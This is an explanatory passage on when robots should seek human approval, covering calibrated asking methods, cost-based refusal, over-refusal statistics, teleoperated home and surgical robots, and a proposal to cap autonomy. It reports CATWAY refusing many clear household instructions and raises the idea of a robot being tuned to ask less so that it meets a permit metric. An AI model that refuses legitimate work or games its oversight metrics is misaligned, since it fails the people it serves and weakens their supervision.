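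Most of the questions in the surgical cases are about facts, such as whether a duct is the cystic duct. A household robot also has to ask about its owner's wishes, which sensors cannot measure. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked for someone's favourite drink when several are on the table. Only the owner can say which drink that is.

### More approvals when more is at stake

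The STAR team added approvals when it moved from artificial bowel to live pigs. Researchers working on general-purpose robots have only gradually begun to consider how much harm a robot could do.

KnowNo, an influential early method from 2023, uses a language model to plan the robot's actions and keeps a set of those that could plausibly be right. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out; if it contains several, the robot asks for help. With two cups on the table, "bring me the cup" would leave two actions in the set. The developer uses examples with known answers to make the set large enough to include the right action at a chosen rate. The method works well for ambiguous requests, but Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, points out that its guarantee covers how often the set includes the right action, not how serious a wrong action would be, and that the guarantee does not carry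 over to a new setting.

According to *Physical AI*, another method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when a situation is unfamiliar, which it measures by how far several versions of the control software disagree, or when the estimated chance of failing at the task is high. It sets both thresholds according to how much human attention is available. This is practical, but the survey notes that the risk estimate covers failure at the task, not physical harm. For example, a robot that pours bleach into the wrong bottle could still have a low estimated risk if it completes the pour.

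Derner instead starts from the harm. His system, CATWAY, estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then chooses to execute, ask or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected loss. He assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about it and 1 to asking about a clear one. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability π, or unsafe. The expected losses are:

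execute: 20 × (1 − π)

ask: π + 2 × (1 − π)

Executing is better only when π is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 100 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 98/99, or about 99%. The operator can therefore demand more caution by changing one number, without retraining. However, these values reflect a preference, and Derner did not derive them from real injuries.

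He tested the system on written instructions, without a moving robot, using three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. Together they made 852 first decisions on 142 unsafe instructions. The system refused 849 times, asked three times and never carried one out. But it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when a model simply chose between executing, asking and refusing.

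These results don't establish that explicit costs prevent harm better than KnowNo's approach. A system using a rule adapted from KnowNo also carried out none of the unsafe instructions, and outside the household examples its results did not differ significantly from CATWAY's. The main advantage of explicit costs is that an operator can see and change them.

Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is not enough to make it ask questions at the right times. Pathak and Krishna raised the stated penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, which should have made the models stop asking. Several still asked on every attempt at every penalty level, and one asked too rarely even when the penalty was low. Their stated confidence was also unreliable. One model reported a confidence of 50 on every slip, and another reported 100 even when it answered that it could not determine the cause. Moving that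 answer from the end of the list to the beginning made some models almost stop choosing it.

The lesson of adding approvals as the stakes rise carries over to general-purpose robots, but the developer has to write it as a separate rule. Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy and stated costs to decide when the robot should ask for approval.

### An open list of tasks

A surgical robot's designer knows every step of the procedure and can decide in advance which ones need a surgeon's approval. A general-purpose robot receives instructions that nobody has listed in advance, so it has to detect that something is wrong with an instruction before it can ask for approval. Current models are often poor at this.

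Yeke and colleagues used photographs from five robotics datasets to test whether AI models hold back when given an instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. They wrote 6,069 such instructions, all harmless-sounding. Some referred to an object that wasn't there, and others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested in their standard form, held back on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%.

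Better prompting raised the robotics model's figure to 93.6%. This large improvement from a simple change suggests that the models could often recognise the problem but acted anyway. But all 6,069 instructions called for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. A developer would also need to know how many good instructions the prompted model refused.

Google DeepMind (2026) has since released Gemini Robotics 2, along with a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark measures whether the model that plans the task refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. The company says the new planning model can also bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. The benchmark measures sensible things, but these are the company's claims about its own product. A stop triggered by distance protects a person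 near the robot better than it protects the objects the robot is handling.

### A supervisor who may be untrained or absent

In the operating room, the person who answers is a trained surgeon who is already watching, knows the patient and is responsible for the outcome. These conditions keep q fairly high and c fairly low. A household robot's owner may never have seen the inside of a boiler, or may be at work when the robot asks.

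*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats this as something the robot can learn to estimate. In its model of a robot exploring an area, one part of the software predicts how well the robot will do alone and another predicts how well it will do with help. The estimate accounts for the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. This corresponds closely to estimating p and q separately, which a confidence threshold doesn't do. Losses in that setting come mostly from the robot getting stuck, so the approach would also need an estimate of harm before anyone used it for irreversible steps.

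The wording of a question can raise q too. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) cites earlier findings that novices and experienced users ask household robots different questions. It argues that a request for help must include what the listener needs to act. A surgeon may understand "confirm the target", but a homeowner may need a photograph with the valve circled and a sentence on what will happen next.

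The robot also has to understand the reply. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, when a simulated person named the cause in the model's own vocabulary, accuracy rose to between 0.70 and 0.81 in the four models measured. When the person said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54 in one model and from 0.77 to 0.48 in another, but hardly changed in the other two. Surgical teams can agree on fixed phrases and practise them, but a manufacturer can't expect this of everyone in a household.

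The models' own questions were not much better. Most questions from the two models that Pathak and Krishna examined most closely were requests for the person to confirm or rule out a cause, usually the model's existing leading explanation. None was an open question about what had gone wrong. Surgeons who read an X-ray expecting reassurance missed most bile duct injuries, and a question that invites a yes could easily have the same effect on a tired owner.

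A surgeon who checks a robot's plan is judging a plan they didn't write, whereas the owner of a household robot often wrote the instruction, so asking the owner to confirm it may only produce the same mistake again. Derner tested this case with a scripted person who answered "Yes, exactly as I said" to questions about unsafe instructions. CATWAY still carried out none of them, but a version that queried the model twice per decision instead of eleven times carried out one household instruction after such a confirmation. A household robot should refuse some steps even when its owner says yes. A surgical robot rarely has to do this because the surgeon has more authority and knowledge than the robot.

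Delays in approval also have different effects when the owner is away. If STAR's operator takes 30 seconds to answer, the patient spends 30 more seconds under anaesthetic, but a homeowner can usually take four hours to answer a question about laundry without causing harm. A household robot can therefore ask many questions that may take hours to answer if they are about chores that can wait, but very few about anything already hot, heavy or moving.

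### A remote operator in the home

1X, which sells a $20,000 humanoid home robot called NEO, supplies the missing expert itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For anything harder, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee operates the robot remotely.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, says that the employee can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and then admitted them by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while someone else is in control. The owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, and 1X blocks cooking completely at first.

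Here the owner approves access to the home, not individual steps. Once the session starts, the employee decides what to pick up, move or throw away. This is weaker than plan approval for a hip replacement, where the surgeon at least sees what the robot will cut. But a person controls every movement, so the main risk is that the employee misunderstands what the owner wants. Having the employee ask the owner before discarding or opening anything would remove much of that risk.

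The ban on cooking follows a different principle from the surgical cases. 1X has excluded the whole activity instead of trying to identify which moments at a stove need approval. This is probably the right choice given an untrained supervisor and a robot of unproven reliability. The ban is easy to reverse later and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### Humanoid robots that removed gallbladders

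In 2026, a team at UC San Diego used humanoid robots for surgery on live animals. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes two operations on "large non-primate mammals". In one, a humanoid removed a gallbladder with a human surgeon as its assistant. In the other, two humanoids worked together.

Surgeons controlled the two robots remotely throughout the operation, although New Atlas writes that the robots finished it "solo". The robots held standard surgical tools fitted with adapters for their hands. Each is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs 27 kilograms, compared with around 800 kilograms for a conventional surgical robot, so a small clinic or field hospital could make room for one. The operations took longer than usual.

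A robot with a general-purpose body doesn't necessarily have general-purpose judgement. These humanoids are teleoperated, like da Vinci, so a separate approval before the cut would add little. The results are evidence that a humanoid can physically perform the steps of a gallbladder removal, but not that it could choose the right duct.

The delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's is more relevant to approval. New Atlas reports that this lag is still a problem. It affects stopping as much as cutting, because a surgeon in another city sees a mistake late and the command to stop then takes time to reach the robot. If a future version did some steps by itself, remote supervision would strengthen the case for approval before an irreversible step, since a stop command would be even less likely to arrive in time.

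### A proposal to cap autonomy by type of contact

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a system for deciding how much a robot may do alone in a particular place. They work for Wybe Labs, which developed two of the proposal's three parts, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. The system separates what a robot can do from what it is allowed to do. A permit covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so the same robot can have more freedom in a warehouse than in a care home.

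Autonomy runs from A0, in which a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, full autonomy, for which no robot can qualify. The permitted level depends partly on contact with people:

- For physical assistance, such as helping someone to stand, the limit is A2. The robot does the task itself under mandatory live supervision.
- For clinical actions on the body, the limit is A1. The robot may only assist, as an instrument of authorised health workers under continuous supervision.

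The humanoids in San Diego would be within the clinical limit because surgeons controlled them. ROBODOC and AquaBeam would probably exceed it, since they cut by themselves once a surgeon approves the plan. The proposal would therefore be stricter on surgical robots than the FDA has been. The stricter limit is reasonable for a general-purpose robot, because such a robot has neither a single well-studied procedure nor a plan designed for one.

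The evidence for the limits is weak, however. Eide and Holt base both of them on a 2022 study of how older people perceive social robots, which can't establish how often a robot would injure someone. Contact is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a robot may do something irreversible without touching anyone, such as throwing away a passport or mixing two cleaning products. A limit based on reversibility as well as contact would cover these cases.

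The proposal handles exceptions better. When something goes wrong, the robot has to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status and move to a safe position before it notifies the responsible person and waits. Eide and Holt also rule out using evidence from an institution to justify giving a robot the same freedom in a private home. STAR's results were weaker in live pigs than on artificial bowel, which is a good reason for this caution.

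Eide and Holt propose that a robot should need at least 400 supervised hours at a care home, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, to earn conditional autonomy near people there. That limit allows one intervention in 400 hours, but 400 hours is too short to establish such a low rate. Even a robot with no interventions in that time could have a true rate of about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Eide and Holt want the numbers to be revised using data from real care homes.

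They should also specify whether a robot's own request for help counts as an intervention. If it does, a manufacturer could reach the threshold sooner by making the robot ask less often. A better measure would count requests for help separately from mistakes the robot made without asking, so that a robot would not lose its permit for asking before a step it couldn't undo.
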